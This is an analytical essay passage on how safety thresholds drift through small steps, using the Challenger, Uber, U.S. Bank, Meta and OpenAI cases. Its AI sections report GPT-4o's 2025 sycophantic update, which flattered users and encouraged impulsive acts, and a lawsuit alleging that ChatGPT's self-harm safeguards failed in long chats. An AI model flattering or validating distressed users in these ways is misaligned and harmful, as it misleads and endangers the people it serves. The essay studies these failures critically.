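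These figures come from the paper that Bazerman has disowned, but the method would be a problem even if someone reproduced them exactly. A person who stopped taking the exercise seriously in round 5 would also approve quickly by round 12, with no thought of cheating. Gino and Bazerman conceded that they could not tell whether people had failed to notice the change or failed to see it as unethical.

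Welsh and colleagues attribute their result to moral disengagement. If they are right, the main experiment supporting a slippery slope is not evidence of ethical fading. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (Reeck, 2025) also lists gradual change among the things that researchers think make disengagement easier. The few things that might hinder disengagement include making a self-interested act and its consequences more salient, and getting people to concentrate on preventing bad outcomes. Placing an estimate of the extra missed harms next to the proposed change might therefore help with people who make excuses as well as people who aren't paying attention.

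People who have broken rules at work give both kinds of explanation. *Exploring the path to corruption*, a study of how people came to take part in corruption, found that those who had paid or taken bribes most often said that it was common practice. People need such an excuse only after they notice the problem. Those who had applied policies or administrative procedures incorrectly most often said they had not considered their behavior corrupt.

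Threshold work looks more like the second case, since it consists of applying and revising procedures. But people gave these explanations afterwards, and someone trying to avoid looking bad would also say "I didn't think of it as corrupt." Participants who had engaged in the more typical kinds of corruption had often considered whether it was safe, and most had concluded that they wouldn't be caught. That suggests the conduct didn't seem ordinary to them. A company could look for the same sign in its own records. An engineer who splits one large change into several parts, each just under the size that triggers a review, has noticed the rule and probably the reason for it.

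### When clear cases become rare

Standards can also drift while the threshold stays the same. People label borderline requests as harmful or harmless, and filters learn from those labels. If the labelers' idea of harm changes over a year, the next version of the filter will change with it, even if nobody decided that it should.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people widen a category when clear examples of it become rare. In one experiment, 48 students each looked at 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. For half the students, the share of faces from the threatening end of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless. The judgments of the other students, who kept seeing the original mix, did not change.

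The researchers found the same pattern in ethical judgments. They asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students started rejecting ambiguous ones they would previously have approved. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it was a natural remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch.

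This effect depended little on the size of the steps. When students had to say which colored dots were blue, they widened the category just as much when blue dots became rare abruptly as when they became rare gradually. They did so even when the researchers warned them, or told or paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer borderline dots blue.

If the same thing happens to people who label requests, a successful safeguard should make them stricter, which is the opposite of the drift people usually worry about. As attackers give up and go elsewhere, clear cases disappear from the queue, and a question about rat poison starts to look suspicious. The reverse effect is more alarming because it would come during a wave of attacks, when leniency is most dangerous. Labelers would see blatant requests all day, and borderline ones might look mild by comparison.

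Other researchers have also found the basic effect. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports it again in two experiments with colors. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, people's idea of mental illness widened as identifiable symptoms became rarer, though the effects were small. But *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* points to findings suggesting that the effect depends on social context, so it may not appear in every workplace.

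Feedback can also reverse the direction in which people's standards shift. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, showed photographs of white blood cells to 25 people without medical training and 21 medical professionals. Participants had to pick out blast cells, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukemia. Partway through, the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%. When participants learned after every picture whether they had been right, they became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal. Without feedback, neither group's standard shifted significantly.

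Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to balance false alarms against misses. When abnormal cells become rare, most of their mistakes are false alarms. People who get feedback see this and raise fewer alarms, so they miss more of the abnormal cells that do appear. Earlier researchers found a similar reluctance to raise alarms among radiologists and airport security staff. Knowing that the target is rare can cause this reluctance even without feedback. The professionals in the blood cell experiment shifted less than the novices, but they did shift, including those who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year.

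Staff who set refusal thresholds know that harmful requests are rare. They also get feedback, but unlike the participants in the experiment, they hear mostly about one kind of error, wrongful refusals. Both facts should push them toward flagging less. The drift toward strictness that Levari and colleagues found seems more likely among contract workers who label requests all day and never hear whether they were right. One company could therefore have labelers getting stricter while its product managers get more lenient, and the filter's behavior would depend on which group had more influence at the time. No experiment has tested either group. A company could test its own labelers cheaply by putting the same fifty borderline requests in their queue every few months and comparing the answers.

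### What accumulates anyway

The arithmetic holds even if the psychology turns out to be wrong. In the earlier example of fifteen monthly rises, the weight the team gave to a missed harm fell by 79%, and it would have fallen by the same amount if everyone on the team had been thinking hard about ethics throughout.

Small steps can also get past reviewers who have no bias. Suppose a company requires senior approval for any change that would raise missed harms by 10% or more. A team could make eight changes that each raise them by 9%, roughly doubling the number of missed harms without needing senior approval. A single change that doubled them would have needed it. The small steps pass because of how the rule is written, so the same thing would happen if a computer applied it.

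Testing creates a similar gap. Imagine that reviewers check each new version of a filter against a fresh sample of 1,000 harmful requests. The current version misses 5% of them and the new one misses 5.5%, so the reviewers should expect about 50 misses from one and 55 from the other. But two such counts will often differ by 10, and occasionally by 20, through chance alone. The reviewers would be quite right to report that they found no clear difference. After ten changes of this size the filter misses 10% of harmful requests, or about 100 in the sample. Anyone who compared that with the original 50 would see it at once, but a reviewer who compares each version only with the last may never have good statistical grounds to object. (Using the same requests for both versions would help, because the reviewers could then read the particular requests that the new version misses.)

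If a company finds that its threshold has drifted a long way, it should not assume that its staff stopped noticing the ethical side of their decisions. A badly written rule or a noisy test could have produced the same record, and the experiments on gradual change are too weak and contradictory to make ethical fading the more likely explanation. The drift could also be deliberate and sensible. A team that learns its filter was too broad may well loosen it in stages so that it can stop if something goes wrong.

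Loosening a threshold in stages is cautious only if the team finds out about any harm from one step before it takes the next. If a missed harm usually takes four months to come to light and the threshold changes every month, the team will have made several more changes before it learns what the first one did.

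## How safety limits were loosened in other industries

For years, NASA kept launching the space shuttle without understanding the damage to seals in its booster rockets. NASA engineers and the manufacturer's engineers disagreed about how far a joint opened under pressure, and the test meant to settle the question was unfinished when Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Investigators later published the memos and questioned the managers. Such records show what professionals wrote while they were loosening a real safety limit, which laboratory studies can't show.

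The space shuttle is the most famous case, but two others, involving a self-driving test car and a bank's money-laundering alerts, are closer to tuning AI safety filters and refusal thresholds, because the staff were adjusting a detection system.

### Burned seals on the space shuttle

Each joint between the segments of a shuttle booster had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to keep hot gas in. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, both increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

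| When | What they learned | What NASA or Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings had eroded on one flight | Decided that this was "not a constraint to future launches" |
| January 1985 | Hot gas had got past primary rings on the coldest launch so far | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
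| June 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every flight |
| December 1985 | A permanent fix was still not ready | Asked to have the problem closed |

The 1984 decision rested on Thiokol's calculation that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and on a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. That left a margin of about 5%. The ring that never sealed had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. NASA's booster managers attributed this to a preflight leak test that was too weak to expose a bad seal, and they continued flying with a stronger test.

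Thiokol and NASA knew that the stronger leak test could expose a good seal to damage. Higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rubber rings, and those holes focused hot gas onto the rings. The joints between segments showed damage on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of flights after the test pressure rose to 200 pounds per square inch. Thiokol recommended the higher pressure anyway, since a gentler test could pass a bad seal, and NASA accepted it. This was an open trade-off between two kinds of error, much like the one in setting a refusal threshold.

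Several engineers saw the danger. John Miller, a branch chief at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, signed a memo in January 1978 that warned of "catastrophic failure". He got no response, and apparently none when he wrote again a year later. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote that a failure in one of these joints would mean "loss of human life". His colleague R. V. Ebeling began a report that October with the word "HELP!" Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but when the Presidential Commission asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

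People at the top of NASA mostly lacked information about the seals. James Beggs, a former head of the agency, said he had no specific concerns about them. NASA's rules required the booster managers to report a launch constraint to more senior officials in the shuttle program, but those officials apparently never heard about this one. This lack of information isn't ethical fading, because people have to know about a danger before they can lose sight of it.

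The managers in between are harder to judge because they discussed the damage before flight after flight. As Barkett and colleagues summarize Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the launch decision, these managers were competent people who sincerely believed the launch was safe because their organization kept giving them reasons to believe it. Vaughan argued that they were not trading lives for a schedule. The commission was harsher, concluding, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That wording covers both managers who knew, and so were gambling with the crew's lives, and managers who only should have known and may have been as sincere as Vaughan thought.

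The documents from the long run of approvals before the final night fit Vaughan's view better. The managers calculated a margin and presented it to each other at reviews, which they would have been unlikely to do if they were hiding a gamble. Ethical fading also describes them poorly, because they were thinking about safety the whole time. They saw the danger but misjudged it, and each successful flight made the misjudgment easier to repeat, a pattern known as normalization of deviance.

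Pressure from above explains some of the steps. In March 1983, less than a week before a launch, an official at NASA headquarters signed a waiver accepting that the joint had no dependable backup seal. Two NASA managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which the official denied. In December 1985 Brian Russell of Thiokol listed 17 reasons for closing the seal problem, although he was on the task force still trying to fix it. When the commission's chairman asked why he would close it then, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, so nobody reminded the reviewers about it. Two of the booster managers later called that entry an error.

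### A one-second delay in a self-driving car

On March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a feature called "action suppression". When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the human operator took over first. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently to avoid something that wasn't there.

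False alarms of this kind can hurt people, because a car that stops suddenly for a plastic bag endangers whoever is behind it. In the eighteen months before the crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Sudden braking may not have caused most of those.

In Tempe the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for jaywalkers. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the one-second delay left only 0.2 seconds to brake. The car hit her at about 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at the system's maximum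 rate would have cut that to about 20 mph. Even without the delay, though, the software would not have braked that hard, because another rule allowed maximum braking only if it could avoid the crash altogether.

Uber had removed two other protections for unrelated reasons. It switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In autumn 2017, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars.

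That left one operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. The NTSB found that her distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators contributed to it.

Whoever designed the delay named the operator as the protection against missed hazards, so this looks more like an open trade-off than like fading. But that protection depended on the operator's attention, which Uber had reason to doubt. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, even though it checked the videos infrequently. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. It seems to have treated phone use as a discipline problem, without considering what it meant for a system that relied on someone looking up within a second.

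The group had no safety division, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. Each change had a technical or operational reason that sounds sensible alone, but together the changes were dangerous. The NTSB gives the company's reason for the delay but not the discussion behind it, so its account doesn't show whether anyone mentioned pedestrians. The Tempe case is therefore weak evidence of ethical fading, though much better evidence of the risk of relying on another layer of protection without testing it.

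After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages, testing as it went, and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it had also improved the software and lowered its top test speed from 45 mph to 25. The delay may well have been preventing some unnecessary emergency stops in early 2018, when its cars drove faster.

### A bank that capped its own alarms

The records from U.S. Bank are the most revealing because its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, had to agree to them. In 2018 U.S. Bancorp accepted a detailed statement of facts from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York as part of a deal to defer criminal charges. The deal also included a $528 million penalty, according to the prosecutors' announcement, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*.

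American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. From 2004, U.S. Bank used software that scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer, much as a safety filter scores a request. A bank would normally choose a cut-off score based on risk and investigate every transaction above it. On the vendor's advice, U.S. Bank instead fixed the number of alerts it would get each month, and that number determined the cut-off score. The bank's tuning committee reduced the number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank was growing.

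The committee justified the cuts in its memos by saying that investigators could better spend their time on alerts from a separate set of 22 rules, which were more likely to detect suspicious activity. This might have been a sound decision if the bank had followed up those alerts, but it also capped the six busiest rules and thinned out alerts by hand. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers set off alerts for wire transfers (some may have been counted twice), and the bank investigated fewer than 100.

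From 2007 at the latest, staff regularly checked what they were missing by investigating a sample of alerts from just below the threshold as if they had been above it. If those alerts had been harmless, the threshold would have been in a reasonable place. By October 2009 they had tested 47, of which 17 led to a suspicious activity report. (The memo reporting this result to the chief compliance officer gives the rate as 26%, but it is 36%.) In November 2011 the employee in charge of the tests put the rate at between 30% and 80% for the four rules he tested.

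FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the US Treasury's parallel case against the bank, puts the average at 50%. At that rate, every two extra investigations would have produced one report. Keeping the caps made sense only to someone who thought missing a report was better than doing two more investigations, and the law did not let the bank make that judgment.

Members of the tuning committee wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had only about 30 investigators and the committee couldn't get more. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that a majority of the customers the tests found would eventually cross a threshold and be investigated then. The employee who came up with this reason admitted to a colleague that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed. The colleague wrote it into the minutes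 anyway. He left out the real reason, the shortage of investigators, partly because he knew the regulator could ask to see the minutes and would disapprove, and partly to protect himself and his supervisor.

A new anti-money-laundering officer who arrived that summer ordered the bank to stop using a fixed number of alerts from its scoring software. In February 2013 the bank replaced that number with a fixed cut-off score, which it chose to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. The new settings would have looked like a proper threshold to anyone reading them, which makes this the clearest example of relabeling among the cases.

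This was not ethical fading, at least by the end, because people don't write pretexts for problems they haven't noticed. An internal document had described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels", and as a risk, as early as 2005. FinCEN concluded that the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people. When the new officers drafted a presentation for the chief executive that described the caps, the former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the program, took the references out. He also scolded the new anti-money-laundering officer for putting a related concern in an email. So the people who controlled the budget were making a calculation, and the people who did the tuning were under pressure to live with it. (FinCEN calls the violations willful, but in its civil cases that word covers reckless disregard, so the memos are better evidence of what people knew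 than the verdict is.)

The first cuts are harder to classify. The committee kept no minutes of the meetings where it reduced the scoring software's quota, and in 2004 its members were following a vendor's recommendation. Some of them may honestly have thought of the cuts as tuning.

Fading may also have affected how staff understood the problem. The employee who wrote the 2009 memo to the chief compliance officer argued for more staff by describing the workload and what "a regulator could very easily argue". The other passages that prosecutors quoted are also about staffing, regulators and fines, and hardly ever about the victims of the crimes that produce dirty money. Employees could have known they were breaking a rule while losing sight of why it existed. But the employee may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade his boss, and prosecutors presumably chose passages that would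 prove knowledge. A filter team that worries only about an auditor has a similar weakness, because it can stop worrying as soon as it finds wording the auditor will accept.

The bank later reviewed six months of transactions without the caps. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. Roughly one alert in eleven led to a report, a much lower rate than in the earlier tests. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the review also covered money transfers that the software had never monitored. But the rate would be likely to fall anyway as investigators looked further below the alert threshold. The bank would have had to set a limit somewhere, and a team that had kept sampling could have defended the limit it chose.

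### When false reports become routine

Ethical fading is supposed to be an everyday condition, so routine paperwork may be a better place to find it than a catastrophe. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College reported in 2015 that lying was widespread among Army officers, who had more requirements than they could meet. Prindle Institute's *The Dangers of Ethical Fading in the Workplace* describes their finding that officers had become "ethically numb" to the consequences. The officers talked about "hand-waving, fudging, massaging, and checking the box".

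Of these cases, this one is closest to the ethical fading that Tenbrunsel and Messick described in 2004, because it involved both euphemisms and the numbness that comes from repetition. The officers loosened their own standard for a truthful report under pressure from requirements set by their superiors. A filter team could face the same pressure if its company demanded a written risk review for every change but gave the team one afternoon to make ten changes.

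Still, the officers' words are ambiguous. Someone who says he "fudged" a report knows it was inaccurate, even if he no longer thinks of it as a lie. That may be ethical fading, or it may be moral disengagement with an excuse that has become habitual. The officers were also explaining themselves to researchers, whose questions could have made them think about the ethics again.

People sometimes apply the term "ethical fading" too broadly. The Prindle Institute, for example, applies it to a hidden admissions process at the University of Illinois that favored applicants with ties to politicians and donors. Some of the staff may have stopped thinking about how unfair the process was, but whoever kept it hidden presumably expected other people to object.

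Normalization of deviance also occurs outside NASA. Sedlar and colleagues (2023) reviewed 33 studies of it in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett and colleagues report that the review found consistent evidence of it in all five industries. This is a good reason to expect it at AI companies too. But it doesn't show much about how common the problem is within any industry, because researchers tend to study it where they expect to find it.

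### The cases nobody investigates

The night before Challenger's launch, managers looked at whether cold weather damaged the O-rings. They compared the temperatures of the flights that had suffered damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no pattern. They had left out the flights without damage. With those included, damage was clearly more common at lower temperatures, occurring on all 4 of the flights at 63°F or below and 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. The joint temperature at launch the next day was 31°F.

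Anyone who studies safety only through disasters will overestimate how often a warning sign is followed by one. Suppose that 1,000 teams loosen a safety limit and ten of them have a disaster. All ten had moved in small steps and overruled an objection, but so had 600 of the 990 teams that came to no harm. Moving in small steps over an objection would still be a warning sign, since none of the 390 more careful teams had a disaster. However, disaster would have followed less than 2% of the time, whereas someone who read only the investigation reports would conclude that it always does.

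Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes for the quality of the records. They acknowledge that these cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. Such cases also cannot show how often a similar adjustment was right. For example, a bank that sampled activity below its threshold, found nothing suspicious and raised the threshold would never appear in an enforcement document.

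Hindsight also changes how people read the evidence. Boisjoly's memo is chilling because readers now know what happened six months later. The official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled that people in the program had thought of the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had", which suggests that they were hearing worse about other parts of the shuttle. Judging how unreasonable the managers were would require the alarming memos about parts that never failed, which accident investigators have little reason to collect.

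This problem affects the U.S. Bank case less than the others. The bank's staff measured at the time what they were missing, so the judgment that the caps were too tight doesn't depend on a later catastrophe. But it is still a case that regulators chose to pursue, and they found it partly by luck, because the examiner who uncovered the caps in 2014 had previously worked at the bank.

The written record is also biased against showing ethical fading. An employee who knows about a harm may write a warning, an excuse or a pretext that an investigator can find years later, but one who never thought about the harm writes nothing about it. Official investigations will therefore tend to find calculation and pressure, as they did at U.S. Bank, even if fading is more common. The lack of fading in their findings is only weak evidence that it is rare.

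Researchers could design a better study by picking cases before anyone knew how they turned out. They could take every threshold change that a group of companies made in a given year and record the reasons staff gave at the time. They could then check what each change had newly let through, as U.S. Bank's staff did when they investigated alerts from just below the cutoff. This would show how often loosening a threshold was sound, and researchers wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. The companies would have to let them keep sampling when the results were bad, which is when U.S. Bank stopped its own sampling.

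## What is known about loosened safeguards at AI companies

Nobody seems to have published an AI company's internal records on refusal thresholds, as prosecutors did with U.S. Bank's memos about its alerts. Outsiders have to rely on what companies announce, what they admit after something goes wrong, what plaintiffs allege and what employees tell reporters. In most known cases, somebody was evidently thinking about harm when the company loosened a safeguard. But companies tend to announce large changes, and ethical fading would be most likely in small, unannounced ones.

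### Meta accepts more missed harms

In January 2025 Meta loosened the filters that automatically remove posts from Facebook and Instagram. These filters judge posts rather than requests to a chatbot, but they too can block harmless content or miss harmful content. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the filters would look only for illegal content and serious violations, and that Meta would act on lesser violations only after users reported them. The filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing anything. He said they had been taking down a lot of posts they should have left alone. He called the change a tradeoff and said, "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

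Zuckerberg stated this trade-off openly, in terms very close to what the fourth engineer in the earlier example wrote in her log. But he called wrongful removals "censorship" and the harmful posts that would stay up "bad stuff", which makes the first error sound much more serious than the second.

Critics objected quickly. In *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, warned that Meta's changes could halt enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence. It also complained that Meta had not properly explained the changes.

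Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* covered the first figures published after the changes. Meta said it had halved its mistakes while rule-breaking content stayed at about the same level in most areas. Violent and graphic content was an exception. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* give later figures for prevalence, which is Meta's estimate of the share of all views that go to a given kind of content.

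| Quarter | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was trying to reduce mistaken removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
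| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in eighteen months, but the looser filters may not account for the whole rise. Better-trained reviewers may have started to recognize violent content that they had previously missed. Meta also said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, so the last figure may not be comparable with the one before it. The two changes that Meta linked to its filters are more informative. It attributed part of the rise in early 2025 to its efforts to avoid mistakes, and when it adjusted its detection technology at the end of that year, prevalence fell by about a fifth. The filter settings evidently affect prevalence, though nobody outside Meta can say by how much.

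Meta's error rate for removals also depends on what the mistakes are compared with. In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten removals was a mistake. Meta put the same mistakes at fewer than one in every 1,000 posts produced, a much lower rate because nearly all posts are harmless. Neither rate measures how many of the posts that the filters now leave up are harmful.

In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its own study of the consequences. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, the researchers used AI models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party, and compared the six months before the change with the six months after. Comments rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had started recommending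 political content more heavily, so the share of comments that were abusive is a more useful comparison than the raw count.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Rise in number | Rise per comment posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | More than 30,000 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | None |

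Lawmakers did receive four times as many threats, as the headline says, but growth in the number of comments accounts for more than half of that rise in ratio terms. Bullying did not become more common per comment. The rise in threats and hate could reflect the weaker filters, angrier politics after a change of president, or both. The classifier was only about 79% accurate. Meta replied that hate speech held steady throughout 2025 in its own data.

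The study's enforcement figures are harder to dismiss. Automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. Many of the posts that the filters stopped removing were presumably harmless, so users had no reason to report them. But Meta was relying on user reports as a backup to catch lesser violations, much as Uber relied on its operators, and those reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

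None of this suggests ethical fading at the top of the company, because Zuckerberg said beforehand which kind of error would increase. He may have misjudged how large the increase would be, or cared about it less than his critics did.

### "More precise" image rules

Two months later, in March 2025, OpenAI relaxed its own safeguards when it added image generation to ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behavior, described the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) as a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to "a more precise approach". The model had previously refused requests such as making someone in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. The new policy allowed images of public figures unless they opted out. It did not ban swastikas completely, because they have legitimate uses in teaching, and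 OpenAI was working on better ways to detect hateful ones. The company set tighter rules for users under 18.

"More precise" would fairly describe a better classifier that applied the same values. Jang credited better technical tools, but she wrote that these, together with a change in the company's thinking, had led to "more permissive policies". The software developer Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, welcomed the "notable relaxation". Someone who read only Jang's summary would have learned of the technical improvement but not the relaxation, which she described later in the post.

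Jang was plainly thinking about the possible harm. Her colleagues often asked themselves whether anyone needed better memes when the same memes could hurt people. She came to think this question was unfair to small everyday pleasures because it weighed them against imagined worst cases. She added that people rarely count what they lose when fear stops something from being made. Her argument supports giving harm less weight relative to the value lost by refusing. She also anticipated and answered the charge that OpenAI was "lowering its safety standards", which someone who had lost sight of the ethics would have had no reason to do.

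Jang wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, but employees still decided what the model would draw, and people can use an opt-out list only if they know about it. A reader asked in the comments what Jang thought about people who are not public figures. A principle of trusting users can reflect humility, or it can pass responsibility to them, which Bandura counts as moral disengagement. Jang's examples of silly refusals suggest that hers reflected at least some humility.

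She gave no commercial reason for the change. The Decoder, a news site, pointed out that competitors such as xAI restricted images less, which may have put pressure on OpenAI. She gave no figures for either kind of error, so the public cannot know how many harmful images the new rules let through.

### An update that "felt" slightly off

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the public case closest to ethical fading. It made the model sycophantic rather than changing a refusal threshold. The model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, to the point of validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

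OpenAI's update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when staff assessed it alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Even careful reviewers can miss this kind of problem if they approve changes one at a time, because the harm comes from combining them.

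Before the launch, the standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no launch test for it. Its main safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users.

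OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and now says that this was the wrong call. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, feedback had shown that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version.

OpenAI described the choice as one between numbers and feelings, and didn't mention anyone who might get hurt. If the people deciding saw it that way at the time, this was probably ethical fading. But they may have lacked information, since the testers hadn't told them about a danger to users and no test measured one. OpenAI also wrote its account a week later, when it had a strong incentive to present the launch as an honest mistake. Notes from the meeting would help settle this if they recorded whether anyone asked how an overly agreeable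 model might affect someone who was furious or unwell.

OpenAI promised to block future launches over behavior problems, even when the only evidence was someone's judgment. It also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and said it would announce subtle updates from then on.

### The self-harm rules in the Raine lawsuit

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at 16. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company twice weakened its rules on self-harm to keep people talking to ChatGPT.

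From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines classed self-harm as inappropriate content that ChatGPT should refuse, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, which told the model to give distressed people a space to feel heard, to encourage them to seek support, and not to "change or quit the conversation". A revised version in February 2025 left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and placed it under guidance to take extra care in risky situations. The Raines' lawyers call this a further weakening. In the passages they quote, OpenAI wrote of "maximizing users' autonomy" and acknowledged that empowering a user can conflict directly with preventing harm.

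The lawyers may describe the original rule too broadly. They say it made ChatGPT refuse any discussion of suicide, but the guidelines they reproduce define the prohibited content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is not what a teenager is asking for when he says he feels hopeless. The lawyers also accept that the 2025 version still included an instruction not to encourage or enable self-harm, and TIME likewise reported that OpenAI had kept such an instruction elsewhere in the document.

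A team that cared about people in crisis might well have made the 2024 change, because "I can't answer that" is a terrible thing to tell them. But if the model never ends the conversation, it can continue for hundreds of messages. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

OpenAI's older safety test may have hidden failures from its staff. The *First Amended Complaint* cites OpenAI figures showing that GPT-4o handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions correctly on that test, but only 73.5% on a newer one that used conversations of several turns. The plaintiffs' lawyers infer that the older test sent a single message each time. The newer test may also have included harder requests, so conversation length may not explain the entire gap. Still, a score of 100% gave even conscientious staff no missed harms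 to think about.

OpenAI disputes that it caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family's original complaint quoted selectively from chats that need more context, but it does not respond to the allegations about the rules.

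Neither side describes ethical fading. In the Raines' account, executives knew that vulnerable users were in danger and wanted engagement anyway. The wording of the rules suggests that whoever wrote them was trying to help people in distress. Lawyers have a reason to allege that executives knew of the danger, since that makes a company look worse than carelessness does, and companies have a reason to write compassionate rules whatever their motives. If the case produces internal emails from the spring of 2024, they may show which account is closer to the truth.

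Other plaintiffs have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general announced on a single day in October 2026, alleging various illegal activities, and five more by private plaintiffs.

### Safeguards that got stricter

Companies also tighten safeguards or hold back products, which is evidence against a simple decline in safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, but in September 2026 it shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The company may have learned from the earlier decision, though two decisions are weak evidence of that. A flagship launch also gets wide attention, so the decision to stop one is little evidence of how a tired team adjusts a filter during routine work.

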